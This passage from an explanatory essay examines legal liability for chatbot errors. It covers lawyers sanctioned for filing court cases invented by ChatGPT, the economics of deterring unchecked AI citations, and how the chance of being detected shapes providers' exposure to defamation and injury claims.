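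A carelessness standard requires courts to decide how much care is reasonable. Legal 500 notes that nobody yet knows how often a company should test its chatbot, or who is responsible when the model comes from an outside supplier. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) urges American courts to hold the companies accountable, since chatbots increasingly cause real harm. Courts could start by comparing a provider's error rate and safeguards with those of its competitors.

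### Lawyers who file invented cases

Riehl checked ChatGPT's answer and didn't publish the accusation. If he had published it, Walters could have sued him too, because American law generally holds people responsible for defamatory statements they repeat. Lawyers have an even clearer duty to check, because under the federal rules a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law.

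In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the two lawyers who relied on cases ChatGPT had invented broke this rule, and Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He objected that they had not checked the cases and had kept defending them after the other side and the court could not find them. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool for help. One of the lawyers said he hadn't realised ChatGPT could invent a case.

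The fine was widely publicized, but lawyers and litigants continued to file invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving material invented by AI. It listed more than 500 by late 2025, and he was adding several a day. Many of the people involved were representing themselves, so no professional body could discipline them.

Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama concluded in July 2025 that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, she removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar.

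She may be right about fines, but the growing number of cases doesn't prove it. That number depends on how many court documents people prepare with AI, how often those documents contain an invented citation that nobody removed, and how often somebody notices. Suppose AI use rises tenfold and courts become twice as likely to notice, because judges now know what to look for. Even if greater care made invented citations half as common in these documents, the number of cases would still rise tenfold (10 × 2 × ½). To measure carelessness, researchers would have to take random samples of court documents from different years and look up every citation.

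The growth does show that the penalties haven't come close to ending the practice, for two likely reasons. The first is that checking takes time. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs two hours to look up every case in a brief. If one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case and courts catch half of those, then by the condition for taking care given earlier, the penalty must be at least $12,000 to make checking worthwhile. A $5,000 fine falls short, although lost clients and public embarrassment may make up the difference.

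The other reason is ignorance of the risk. A lawyer who thinks ChatGPT cannot invent cases sees no benefit in checking, and no fine will change his mind until he learns otherwise. High default trust in AI can therefore stop a penalty from deterring people who would respond to it if they knew the error rate. Publicity about *Mata* should have warned most lawyers by now, but many people who represent themselves in court have probably never heard of it.

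### How large the threat is

In other respects, court documents are unusually well suited to deterrence. The opposing lawyer can check a cited case in minutes and gains by finding an invented one. The signature shows who is responsible, and a judge can impose the penalty without waiting for a separate lawsuit. Few other people who pass on AI answers face anything similar. The man in the pharmacy queue, for example, would have risked no more by reading his answer off a chatbot than by guessing.

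A user who has kept a copy of a false answer can usually trace it to its provider easily, but the chance that anyone notices the error varies much more. People search for their own names, and their friends tell them about alarming results, so false statements about named people have a fair chance of being discovered. If the woman in the pharmacy became ill after taking her cold remedy, she might never suspect the combination of medicines. If she did, she would still need to prove that she had relied on the chatbot and that the two medicines had caused her illness. Minor errors, such as a wrong date for a painting, are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

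These differences matter a lot because successful claims are rare. If one false answer in a million led to an award of $1 million, the average false answer would cost the provider $1, compared with 15 cents in the earlier example about lost subscriptions. If only one in 100 million did, the average cost would be one cent. The legal threat is therefore likely to make providers more careful about named individuals and life-threatening advice than about ordinary facts.

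An award also deters only a company that can pay it. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan by Delaware officials to give legal personhood to firms run entirely by AI systems. Starbuck could collect a large award from Google, but such a firm might have almost no assets. Unless the law required it to carry insurance or made its owners liable, the people it harmed could win in court and still receive very little.
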